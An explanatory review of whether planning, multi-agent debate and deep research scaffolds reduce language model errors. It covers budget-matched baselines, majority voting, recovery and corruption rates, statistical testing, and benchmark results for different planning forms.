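# Do planning, multi-agent debate and deep research reduce errors in language model outputs?

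## What planning, debate and deep research steps are

Planning, multi-agent debate and deep research are scaffolds, which are fixed procedures that determine which prompts a language model gets, in what order, and how to combine its outputs. Developers build them around large language models to try to reduce errors. In planning, a model writes down the steps of a task before any of them are carried out. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model, or several different models, answer the same question, receive one another's answers and revise their own. A deep research agent searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations.

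A scaffold is slower and more expensive than asking a single question, because it calls the model more often and produces more text. Anyone deciding whether to add one needs to know whether it reduces errors, and whether using the same amount of computation in a simpler way would reduce them as much.

### Sampling and reasoning traces

A language model generates text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Software that always picks the most probable token will give nearly the same output every time. More often, it draws at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens come up. One different token early on can change everything after it, so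 two runs on the same question may end in different answers. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a temperature of 0, which means always picking the most probable token, to get one stable answer per problem, and 0.7 to get ten varied ones.

One example can illustrate all three scaffolds. *Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (Krishna et al., 2024) contains 824 test questions, each of which needs facts from at least two Wikipedia articles. One question asks who won the Academy Award for best costume design sixteen years before Leonardo DiCaprio won best actor. DiCaprio won in February 2016, so the answer is Lindy Hemming, who won for *Topsy-Turvy* in March 2000. But each ceremony honours films from the previous year. A model that correctly subtracts to get 2000, then looks for the best costumes among the films of 2000, will arrive at Janty Yates, who won for *Gladiator* in March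 2001. The same model might well name Hemming in some runs and Yates in others.

Many current models are reasoning models, which generate intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they write the answer. In the trace, a model may set out the dates, do the subtraction and check the result. Users once had to ask for such text with a phrase like "Let's think step by step", but developers now train models to produce it unasked. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) uses the term "thinking tokens" for the tokens in this intermediate reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer. Reasoning traces have made the single-model baseline, in which one model answers once with no scaffold, harder to outperform. A reasoning model may already split the costume question into parts and catch the confusion over years in its trace, which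 is much of what a scaffold is meant to do.

### The costume question in three scaffolds

A planning scaffold divides the work between a planner, which writes the steps, and an executor, which carries them out. Often one model plays both parts under different prompts. For the costume question, the planner might write three steps: find the ceremony at which DiCaprio won best actor, go back sixteen ceremonies, and look up the costume award there. The executor then follows these steps, from memory or with a search tool, and returns a name. In the simplest version, both parts fit into one prompt; Wang and colleagues just told the model to devise a plan and then carry it out. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) prints a stricter planner prompt, under which the executor must need "ZERO judgment calls", so every step names the tool, the exact arguments and what to do with the result. The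 argument for decomposing a task this way is that small steps are easier than the whole, and that a list written beforehand makes the model less likely to skip a step, which is the problem Wang and colleagues set out to fix. Much depends on how the plan is worded. A plan that counts in ceremonies avoids the trap in the costume question, whereas a plan with the step "find the winner for 2000" leaves the executor to catch it, and the executor may not be allowed to question the plan.

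In a multi-agent debate, several instances of a model first answer the question separately. A program then pastes each instance's answer and reasoning into the prompts of the others and asks for an updated response, and it may repeat this for further rounds. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) described one of the first versions. Suppose that three copies of a model receive the costume question, and two answer Hemming while one answers Yates. Copies of a single model can disagree like this only because of sampling. In the second round, the copy that answered Yates has two arguments in its prompt that count from ceremony to ceremony, and it may change its answer after processing them. Debate is meant to reduce errors by having each instance check the others' reasoning and correct its own, and the group might even reach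 a right answer that no instance started with. However, the procedure does not guarantee which way the answers will change, and a fluent argument for Yates could persuade the other two copies.

A deep research agent repeatedly plans a search, runs it, reads some of the pages and updates its notes until it has enough to write an answer. The survey *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into query planning, information acquisition, memory management and answer generation. For the costume question, the agent would look up DiCaprio's award, note the date of the ceremony, use that date to form a second query about March 2000, and cite the page where it found Hemming's name. This process is expected to reduce errors because the answer rests on documents that a reader can open, not only on what the model retained from training. Plain retrieval-augmented generation also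 fetches documents and adds them to the prompt, but it typically follows a fixed routine, while a deep research agent chooses each new search based on what the last one found.

These terms are loosely defined. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies and found no agreed definition of debate. Some definitions require the agents to reach a common answer, others do not, and some include a judge who decides. The review's own criteria require two or more agents that discuss the same task and can present opposing arguments over several rounds. This excludes a single model criticising its own draft. It also excludes a team whose members each do a different part of the job and pass on the result, so a planner working with an executor is not a debate. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reserves "deep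 research" for systems that reconcile many sources in a structured report, and classes the search for a scarce fact as deep search. The costume question is therefore too small for deep research, and a more typical request would be a history of the costume award and its controversies. One scaffold can also contain another, since every deep research agent includes some kind of planner.

### The kinds of error

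"Fewer errors" can mean several things, and a checker needs different material to detect each of them.

| Kind of error | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer | The model names Yates | The right answer |
| Failed task | Told to correct the winner in a database, an agent changes the wrong record | The database afterwards |
| False statement in a long text | A biography of Hemming gets one date wrong among forty correct facts | Evidence on every statement |
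| Unsupported or invented citation | A report cites a page with nothing about costumes on it, or a page that does not exist | The cited page |
| Omission | A history of the award leaves out a major dispute | A list of what the history should contain |

A report can make one of these errors without the other. It may state correctly that Hemming won but cite a page about the 2016 ceremony. The statement is then true but lacks claim support, which is the match between a statement and the source cited for it. If a report accurately repeats a mistake in its source, the statement has claim support but is false.

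A step that reduces one kind of error can increase another. Du and colleagues observed that when debating models write a biography together, they tend to disagree about uncertain facts and leave them out. The researchers present this as an improvement, and it does reduce false statements. But some uncertain facts are true, so leaving them out should also produce more omissions, which a test that counts only false statements would miss. Similarly, an agent that consults sources may get more facts right, but it can also cite them incorrectly, an error that a model answering from memory without references can't make. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* requires a report to be grounded in the evidence, consistent across sources, and complete. Requiring all three makes sense because a report can be perfectly grounded while leaving out most of what it should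 cover.

Planning can replace one cause of failure with another. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between an executor that departs from its plan and one that follows a plan badly suited to the task. Both count as the same failure in a success score, but they need nearly opposite remedies, with stricter enforcement of the plan in the first case and more freedom to revise it in the second.

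Even judged only by the final answer, a step can introduce errors as well as fix them. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes several ways a debate can lose right answers. An instance may adopt the majority's view uncritically, the others' reasoning may unsettle a sound argument, or the final vote may reject a correct answer that one instance had already given. It is therefore useful to measure separately the recovery rate, which is the share of wrong answers a step corrects, and the corruption rate, which is the share of right answers it makes wrong.

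### More computation as the rival explanation

Decomposition, mutual correction and outside evidence are all explanations based on the scaffold's design. But any improvement might instead arise because the scaffold uses more computation, which may help in almost any form. Three debaters who answer in each of three rounds produce nine answers, so any advantage over a model that answered once is unlikely to come from discussion alone. Tran and Kiela make this objection to much of the research on teams of models, which typically use more tokens than the single model they are compared with. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) frames the question in the way most useful to a developer, by asking which structure of computation is best for a fixed budget.

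Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, is the easiest structure to set up. A program asks one model the same question several times, at a temperature that lets the answers vary, and returns the most common final answer. No run receives another run's output. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) identifies this as the main contrast with debate, where each round depends on the previous round's outputs.

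Suppose a model answers the costume question with Hemming 60 percent of the time and Yates 40 percent. A majority vote across nine independent runs will return Hemming about 73 percent of the time. If the two probabilities are reversed, the vote will return Hemming only about 27 percent of the time. Voting returns the model's most likely answer more often than a single run does, whether or not that answer is right, and it can never return an answer that no run produced. It also requires answers that can match exactly, such as names, numbers or multiple-choice options. Two research reports will never match word for word, so a developer who generates several has to choose among them another way, for example with a model judge, a language model that scores the outputs of other models.

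A fair test of a scaffold therefore compares it with an alternative on a matched budget, meaning that both can use the same amount of computation. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) is a clear example, comparing three debaters over three rounds with a majority vote over nine independent samples from the same model. If the debate beats a single answer but not the majority vote, exchanging arguments has added nothing beyond the benefit of repeated sampling.

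Studies differ in how they equalize the computation given to the methods they compare. *MADIAVE* (2025), a study of debate in extracting product attributes, matches the number of model calls by comparing two agents over five rounds with ten separate runs. But a call late in a debate includes the earlier answers in its prompt and so uses more tokens than a fresh question, and the study describes the two methods only as "call-comparable". Tran and Kiela match thinking tokens instead. A single model may use the whole allowance in one call, while each worker in a chain of four gets a quarter of it. Their measure excludes prompts, so the text that workers pass to one another isn't counted, which if anything favors the team.

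The rival explanation applies less to deep research than to planning or debate without tools. Copies of one model that plan or debate without tools can draw only on the question and their training, and the same is true of nine runs and a vote. A search can supply a fact that the model never learned, which resampling cannot reliably do. The harder comparison for a deep research agent is with the same model using the same search tool in a simpler routine, with a budget that covers searches and page reads as well as tokens.

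## How to measure whether an added step reduces errors

For a fair comparison, an evaluator has to match the budgets and also decide, before looking at any results, which error to count, which simpler methods to include, and how to tell a real difference from chance.

### The error and the baselines

The evaluator first picks a kind of error and a rule for scoring it, such as an exact match with the right answer. The same rule has to apply with and without the added step, or a change of format can be mistaken for a change in accuracy. For example, if the scoring program can't extract a model's correct first answer but can extract the same answer from a cleaner revision, the step gets credit for a correction it didn't make. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates these format repairs from real changes of content. Format can also make a step look worse than it is. In *The Cost of Consensus*,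 a limit of 350 tokens per reply cut off most of the answers that Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, gave in the last round of debate on multiple-choice exam questions. Debate scored 26.3 points below self-revision under that limit, but the gap was only 3.3 points with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

Besides one answer and a majority vote, a careful comparison needs two more baselines. One model that reasons for longer tests whether more text in a single attempt is enough. Self-revision, in which a model gets back its own earlier answer and nobody else's, tests whether a second look is enough. *The Cost of Consensus* included all but the plain vote in a test of Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, on arithmetic word problems with unusually large numbers:

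| Condition | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One short answer | 25.6% | 207 |
| One longer answer, with checking | 43.5% | 630 |
| Ten copies debating | 58.8% | 18,240 |
| Ten copies revising alone | 61.0% | 5,396 |
| Ten copies shown solutions to unrelated problems | 63.2% | 13,410 |

Debate more than doubled accuracy compared with one short answer, but it scored 2.2 points lower than having the copies revise alone, and it cost over three times as much. Even solutions to unrelated problems helped more than the other copies' arguments did. A vote on the first-round answers would have been easy to beat, because at least one of the ten copies started with the right answer on only 39.7 percent of the problems. An evaluator with a single baseline could have concluded either that debate helps or that it doesn't, depending on the baseline.

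Longer thinking can also be a weak baseline. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that a model with 16,000 thinking tokens was about 22 percent more accurate when it split them among parallel attempts than when it had to keep extending a single attempt. A scaffold that is more accurate than the extended attempt may therefore still be less accurate than a vote among parallel attempts.

### Matching the budget

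Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, lists six resources that an evaluator can match: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples, and calls to outside tools. Others count model calls. No comparison can hold everything equal, so the evaluator should declare in advance which resources matter. The match need not be exact. A baseline that does at least as well with no more of those resources rules out a gain from the scaffold's structure. To show a gain, the scaffold has to beat a baseline that used at least as much. When a debate starts from independent answers, a vote on those answers provides a baseline that uses fewer resources than the full debate. Across published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer and the study also reported a baseline with repeated sampling. In 53 of them, the multi-agent system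 had no advantage over repeated sampling.

Which method does better can depend on which resource the comparison holds equal, because debaters read far more than they write. In the Qwen test, copies that debated wrote 2,428 tokens and copies that revised alone wrote 2,336, so a budget in output tokens would treat the two methods as about equal. But the prompts came to 15,812 tokens for the debaters and 3,060 for the copies working alone.

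Giving two methods the same token limit doesn't guarantee that they use the same number of tokens either. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, a three-sample vote and a two-agent debate could each generate up to 960 tokens per question. On questions that required combining several facts, Llama 3.1 8B typically generated 26 tokens when voting and 518 when debating, and the debate cost about 2.4 times as much money. Limits set through a provider's API cause further problems, which complicated Tran and Kiela's equal-token study.

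Comparing methods by elapsed time favours those that run in parallel. Nine independent samples take about as long as the slowest of them, whereas a three-round debate has to finish each round before starting the next. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) estimates elapsed time by counting tokens on the longest chain of steps that must run in sequence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) ranked 14 models by efficiency on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The ranking barely changed when total tokens replaced output tokens (a correlation of 0.987), but it changed a great deal when elapsed seconds did (0.270).

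The token budget can also change which system scores higher. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, found that Llama 3.3 70B led on GSM8K when each answer could use 256 tokens, with 62.4 percent against 48.6 for GPT-OSS 20B. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS led with 94.9 percent. They compared models, not scaffolds, but a scaffold that needs several long replies could also score lower under a tight limit. Testing at more than one budget would show whether it does.

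### Testing the difference

Every condition should receive the same questions so that the evaluator can compare results question by question. Most questions will come out the same either way, so the evidence comes from those that only one method gets right. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), which studied self-revision in 29 open models, Phi-4-reasoning-plus revised its answers to GSM8K's 1,319 problems. It corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 right answers to wrong ones. McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least that uneven if gains and losses were equally likely, and a split of 27 to 31 would be common. In *Statistical Scouting*, when Ministral used voting on 150 GSM8K problems instead of answering once, it gained 3 right answers and lost 27. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries.

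Pairing scores by question makes small differences easier to detect. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. If two models score around 50 percent and the evaluator treats their scores as unrelated, the gap between them must be at least about 11 points to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points. Also averaging several answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4 points, because averaging removes much of the variation between a model's own runs.

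Evaluators often underestimate how many questions they need. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that a common shortcut for planning paired comparisons gives half the required number of questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small.

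### A budget-aware evaluation

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that debate beat a single answer but lost to a majority vote over the same number of responses. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, compared several reasoning methods with voting at equal budgets of up to 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question, and voting usually won. Their samples were small, however, and they gave no confidence intervals.

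*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) repeated the exercise with statistical tests. Mirzaei drew 16 independent solutions to each question from a small Qwen2.5 model and calculated how accurate majority votes over 1 to 16 of them would be. With the resulting curve of accuracy against tokens, one can compare any rival method with a majority vote that uses the same number of tokens. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 150 GSM8K problems, accuracy rises from 70.1 percent with one sample to 80.9 percent with 16.

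Three copies debating for two rounds scored 74.0 percent, an apparent gain of about four points over one sample. But the debate used 2,539 tokens per problem, and a vote using the same number of tokens scored 79.2 percent. Mirzaei estimated the uncertainty in this difference with a bootstrap, redrawing the set of questions 10,000 times with replacement. The 95 percent interval placed debate 0.7 to 10.0 points below the vote. Although that interval excludes zero, the difference was no longer significant after a Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when several methods are tested at once because one may stand out by luck.

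Mirzaei made 36 such comparisons, covering seven methods, three model sizes and two maths benchmarks. No method was significantly better than voting with equal compute, 10 results were significantly worse, and 26 were inconclusive. The inconclusive results don't show that the methods are as good as voting, because a test with 150 questions can reliably detect only differences of at least about five or six points. Mirzaei measured compute by counting only generated tokens, which favours methods that reread a lot of text. Counting prompt tokens as well increased one method's deficit on the smallest model from 7.7 to 9.1 points.

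### Recovery and corruption

A net difference hides two opposite flows. Let A be the share of answers that are right before the added step, W the recovery rate and Q the corruption rate. Then:

accuracy after = A(1 − Q) + (1 − A)W

The first term is the right answers that stay right after the added step, and the second is the wrong answers that the step fixes. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this formula is exact for any set of questions scored before and after the step under the same rule.

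Suppose that an added step corrects 20 percent of a model's wrong answers (W) and turns 5 percent of its right answers wrong (Q). For every hundred questions, a model that starts at 70 percent accuracy corrects 6 of its 30 wrong answers and loses 3.5 of its 70 right ones, so it rises to 72.5 percent. A model that starts at 90 percent gains only 2 right answers and loses 4.5, so it falls to 87.5 percent.

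The step helps when its gains exceed its losses, which means (1 − A)W > AQ, or equivalently W/Q > A/(1 − A). Accuracy breaks even at A = W/(W + Q), which is 80 percent in this example. Reitich notes that the recovery rate W must be more than 3 times the corruption rate Q for a model at 75 percent accuracy, and more than 19 times at 95 percent. At 95 percent, a corruption rate above about 5.3 percent does net harm even if the step fixes every wrong answer. Repeating the step doesn't help a model that starts above the break-even point. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that if the rates stayed constant, further rounds would move accuracy towards that point from either side, and the model that fell from 90 to 87.5 percent would next fall to 85.6.

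This helps explain why gains shrink or reverse as base models improve, since a better model has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to lose. The rates at which answers are fixed or lost may also change, because the remaining errors are probably harder to fix, though a stronger model may also be better at keeping a right answer. In *The Cost of Consensus*, moving from the 7-billion to the 32-billion version of Qwen2.5 raised the accuracy of a single answer from 25.6 to 51.5 percent. Accuracy after debate was almost the same, at 58.8 percent with the smaller model and 58.6 percent with the larger, so the gain from debate fell from 33 points to 7.

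Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, and *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) also report that teams help less as models improve. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that, across 260 configurations, teams helped when the single agent's accuracy was below about 45 percent and hurt when it was higher. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested this rule in a new setting, but results varied too much between models and tasks to show whether the gain declined with capability. The 45 percent figure is best treated as a fit to one collection of tasks, since the break-even point changes with W and Q.

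Recovery and corruption rates apply only to the step and questions on which they were measured. For 500 arithmetic problems, Reitich gave Llama 3.2 the solutions written by Mistral, another open model. Llama then corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 percent. When Mistral was given Llama's solutions instead, it corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6 to 85.2 percent. A large gain in accuracy can also hide new errors. Zhang found that Llama 3.1 8B improved by 25.5 points on GSM8K by revising its answers, even though it changed 19.1 percent of its right answers to wrong ones.

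Total scores don't show how often a step fixes wrong answers or breaks right ones. In a historical example that Reitich reanalyses, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after revising its work. It could have fixed none of its 9 errors and broken 8 right answers, or fixed all 9 and broken 17. An evaluator therefore needs to record each question's result before and after the step.

Recovery should also be compared with what guessing would achieve. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) notes that on a question with four options, a model that rejects its first answer and guesses among the others will recover a third of its errors on average. When several copies of a model vote at the end, the formula should be applied to the group's answer before and after discussion, because revision can make individual answers worse on balance without lowering the accuracy of the vote, as *Refining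 Over Resampling* (2026) explains.

### Faults that remain after matching

A benchmark can be too easy to show a difference. In Mirzaei's test, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.1 percent on GSM8K with one sample and 93.4 percent with a vote over 16, which leaves little room for any method to do better. A model may also recall answers it could not work out if the questions were in its training data. The arithmetic problems in *The Cost of Consensus* use unusual numbers partly to prevent this.

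Developers may tune the prompts and settings of their own scaffold but neglect those of the methods they compare it with. The short answer in the Qwen test scored 25.6 percent with a prompt that asked for at most four lines, and a prompt that allowed more work raised the score to 43.5 percent. The vote that lost 27 of Ministral's right answers ran at a temperature that its evaluators suspect was wrong for arithmetic. Debate appeared better because it scored 79.3 percent and the vote scored 74.7, but a single answer at temperature 0 scored 90.7.

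Model judges introduce their own biases. Mirzaei had models choose the best of eight solutions they had written, then compared their choices with the most common answer among the eight. On competition maths, the smallest model's choices were right 46.7 percent of the time, while the most common answer was right 58.0 percent of the time. That model picked the first solution in the list about three-quarters of the time. Reitich also found that reordering the same four candidates changed which one a judge selected. An evaluator can vary the order and check a sample of verdicts against human labels. These checks matter most for research reports, where a reliable answer key is hard to build. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) recommends keeping the comparison paired when combining automatic scores with human labels.

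Results from small models may not carry over to frontier ones. Wang, Jain and colleagues found that voting beat Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a model explores and scores partial solutions, on a number puzzle with GPT-3.5, but Tree of Thoughts won by a wide margin with GPT-4. In Mirzaei's tests on competition maths, choosing an answer by judging was 11.3 points worse than counting votes at 1.5 billion parameters, but only 1.3 points worse at 7 billion, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. Repeated self-revision did not catch up in this way and still trailed a vote using the same compute by 3.6 to 10.1 points. Since scale removes only some weaknesses, a developer using a frontier model has to measure recovery and corruption on that model.

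## Choosing a form of planning and what it gains

Planning scaffolds differ in when the model writes the plan, whether the plan can change, and how many plans the model tries. Each choice affects accuracy and the amount of compute used. On some tasks, an agent does better without a plan.

### The forms of planning

The usual alternative to a planning scaffold is ReAct, a loop with no declared plan. At each turn the model writes some brief reasoning and chooses one action, such as a search, and the software adds the result to the prompt. On the costume question, a ReAct agent might look up DiCaprio's award and only then decide what to search for next. The agent can respond to what it finds, but its prompt need not list the remaining steps.

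Plan-then-solve prompting, as in Plan-and-Solve, is the simplest way to add a plan, and the model gets no outside information between steps. Decomposition into subquestions uses a separate model call for each step. In least-to-most prompting (2022), the model lists simpler questions and answers them in order, adding each answer to the prompt for the next. The costume question would take three calls, and a mistake in the first answer would usually make the other two wrong.

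For agents that act in an environment, Oota and colleagues built four more elaborate forms:

- **Fixed plan:** the model writes every step before the first action and never changes them.
- **Revised plan:** the agent carries out one step, looks at the result and rewrites the remaining steps if necessary.
- **Hierarchy:** an orchestrator splits the task into subgoals, hands them to workers and combines what they return.
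- **Several candidates:** the model writes several plans, the agent runs each one separately, and a model judge picks the most promising trajectory.

An agent could correct a faulty step such as "find the winner for 2000" after reading how the awards are dated, but only if it can revise its plan.

### Early gains and a later retest

The first planning prompts had fairly narrow aims. According to the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), Plan-and-Solve reduced missing steps in a model's reasoning, while ReWOO, a fixed-plan method from 2023, saved tokens. ReWOO's planner leaves placeholders for facts it doesn't have yet, tools fill them in, and a final model call writes the answer. A ReAct agent, by contrast, processes a growing record of observations at every turn.

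Researchers designed these methods for models that did not reason before answering. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) retested several of them on four such models. The tasks included stacking blocks, delivering packages and moving hospital patients between beds, and a program checked every action against formal rules. The table gives the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks that each model completed. The model had to write a complete plan in the first four rows and acted step by step in the last.

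| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request for a plan | 12.5 | 57.5 | 25.0 | 45.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" first | 27.5 | 77.5 | 22.5 | 62.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 17.5 | 75.0 | 22.5 | 65.0 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 17.5 | 42.5 | 15.0 | 35.0 |
| ReAct | 7.5 | 40.0 | 12.5 | 32.5 |

Plan-and-Solve, which in this study asked for a sketch of four to ten subgoals before the full plan, helped three of the four models. None of the gains remained significant after a Holm correction, but with 40 tasks, only a difference of about 25 points or more would have. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped about as much or more, but used about 50% more tokens. Tree of Thoughts used 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and lowered success for three models.

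ReAct did worse with every model than a direct request for a complete plan. The environment allowed a ReAct agent to retrieve the whole task description, write a full plan and then carry it out, but the agents usually acted without checking the current state. About two-thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks ended with an action that the rules did not allow. The test ended an attempt after one such action, whereas an environment that only reported the error would have favoured ReAct.

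A planning prompt did little to help models notice when a task was impossible. With Plan-and-Solve, the four models recognised the problem in only one of 40 attempts at such tasks.

### Models that already reason

If step-by-step reasoning provides most of the benefit of a planning prompt, models that already reason without being asked should gain less from such a prompt. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) tested this indirectly with GPT 5.3 Codex, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5. For each of 36 problems, the agent wrote a program and then extended its own code as the requirements changed, for a total of 196 stages across all problems. One prompt told the agent to solve the stage, and another required it to write a plan first.

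With the plan, the share of stages that passed every test fell for all three models, by 3.6 points on average. GPT 5.5's share fell from 14.8 to 8.2 percent. These strict scores include tests from earlier stages, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. On the core tests for the current stage alone, planning raised the pass rate by 0.8 points. The plans also led to simpler, less repetitive code. The comparison probably overstates the harm, because the scores without a plan came from each model's best run. However, a smaller budget does not explain the drop, since the agents with a plan spent slightly more per stage on average.

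Results for smaller decisions are also mixed. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), a small Qwen3 model had to find the right software tools for a request. Adding a reasoning or planning step before each search raised one measure of accuracy from 0.316 to 0.331 but lowered another from 0.531 to 0.496. Turning on the built-in reasoning of three general-purpose models did not reliably help either. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus think before each action in a simulated physical environment. They did better on perception and planning tasks but worse on tasks that required precise movement, such as alignment and navigation.

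Benchmarks may not reflect everyday use. Some programmers now store plan files for agents alongside their code, but *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) lists as an open question whether those files improve the resulting work.

### How the agent forms compare

Oota and colleagues ran each form on every task in four benchmarks. With DeepSeek-V4, the strongest of their three models on most of these tasks, the success rates in percent were:

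| Form | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Code repair (SWE-bench Verified) | Web tasks (WebArena) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no plan | 44.0 | 38.4 | 45.5 |
| ReAct with a plan in its prompt | 48.0 | 36.0 | 47.2 |
| Fixed plan | 55.6 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Revised plan | 63.3 | 39.5 | 38.9 |
| Hierarchy | 84.0 | 44.2 | 53.7 |
| Several candidates | 91.8 | 40.0 | 58.0 |

Adding a plan to a ReAct agent's prompt made little difference. Across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the success rate rose in six and fell in six, by at most 4.4 points. One reason is that agents often depart from the plan when nothing makes them follow it.

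The larger gains came from software that controlled the agent according to the plan, and even those depended on the task. On web tasks, DeepSeek did worse with a fixed or revised plan than with plain ReAct. On the fourth benchmark, Mind2Web, which also tests web navigation, no form of planning beat ReAct for DeepSeek. It completed fewer than 6 percent of tasks under any of them.

The scores for several candidates were obtained with a larger budget, because the agent carries out every plan before the judge chooses. Part of the hierarchy's lead may also come from extra work, since its household plans averaged 13 steps while revised plans averaged 4. Oota and colleagues checked how much repetition alone could explain. Always picking whichever of the fixed, revised and hierarchical forms would solve each household task would reach 89.8 percent with DeepSeek, while three retries with the hierarchy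 alone reached 96.3 percent. Much of the apparent benefit of matching the form to each task therefore comes from making another attempt.

The models were also poor at choosing a form of planning. In 11 of the 12 combinations, letting the model pick a form for each task did worse than using the single best form for every task. A developer doesn't know the best form in advance, but can find a good one by testing a sample of tasks.

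### Plan formats on hard web tasks

*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović et al., 2026) varied how the planner words its plan. Of 381 WebArena tasks, it used the 158 that a web agent without a separate planning step had failed in all 25 attempts, five with each of five models. The planner saw the goal and a screenshot of the first page, then wrote its plan as a numbered list of subgoals, a checklist of requirements, pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) or a narrative paragraph. The executor could take up to 30 actions, and each setup was run five times per task.

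The researchers split the success rate into the share of tasks solved at least once and the consistency with which the agent repeated those successes:

success rate = share solved at least once × consistency on those tasks

Each cell in the table gives the share solved at least once, then the consistency, both in percent. The same model planned and acted.

| Plan format | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
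|---|---|---|---|
| List rewritten at every step | 5.1 / 42 | 5.1 / 55 | 9.5 / 39 |
| Fixed list | 5.1 / 42 | 2.5 / 85 | 5.7 / 53 |
| Fixed checklist | 4.4 / 35 | 5.1 / 75 | 7.6 / 58 |
| Fixed pseudocode | 4.4 / 34 | 3.2 / 80 | 8.2 / 43 |
| Fixed narrative | 5.1 / 75 | 3.8 / 63 | 7.6 / 73 |

Zambrano and colleagues conclude that static plans are more consistent, and in their records, agents that replanned got stuck in loops or marked subtasks as finished too early. But they measure consistency only on tasks that an agent solved at least once. Multiplying consistency by the share of tasks solved at least once gives Gemini, with plans in list format, a success rate of 3.7 percent with replanning and 3.0 percent without. Qwen also did slightly better with replanning, and GPT-4.1-mini did equally well both ways. A fixed plan written as a narrative brought Gemini to 5.5 percent, so wording mattered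 at least as much as replanning. These differences are small, since 5.1 percent of 158 tasks is only eight tasks.

More attempts, rather than planning, may explain some of the successes that Zambrano and colleagues report on these tasks. They credit planning with all of them because the agent without a planner had solved none of the tasks. But an agent with a 1 percent chance of solving a task would fail 25 times in a row about 78 percent of the time. With 195 attempts, the number made at each task across all the planning setups, the same agent would have about an 86 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Of the 158 tasks, 45 were solved by at least one planning setup, but finding out how many of these needed a plan would take a fresh set of attempts by the original agent.

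### Different models as planner and executor

Zambrano and colleagues also tried every pairing of their three models. In 18 of 24 comparisons, an executor solved more tasks at least once with another model's plan than with its own. The highest share of tasks solved at least once was 10.7 percent, when Gemini followed lists written by GPT-4.1-mini. But that pairing's consistency was 47 percent, so its success rate was about 5.0 percent, slightly below the 5.5 percent that Gemini reached with its own narrative plans.

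The gain is much larger when the planner is a stronger model. In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3-Coder, a small open model, investigate a software bug until it first tried to edit the source code. The system then blocked the edit and gave the record of its work so far to GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote one repair plan. Qwen continued with the plan in its prompt. Success on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified rose from 50.2 to 65.0 percent. The planner cost about five cents per task. Total token use fell slightly, so the gain did not come from using more tokens.

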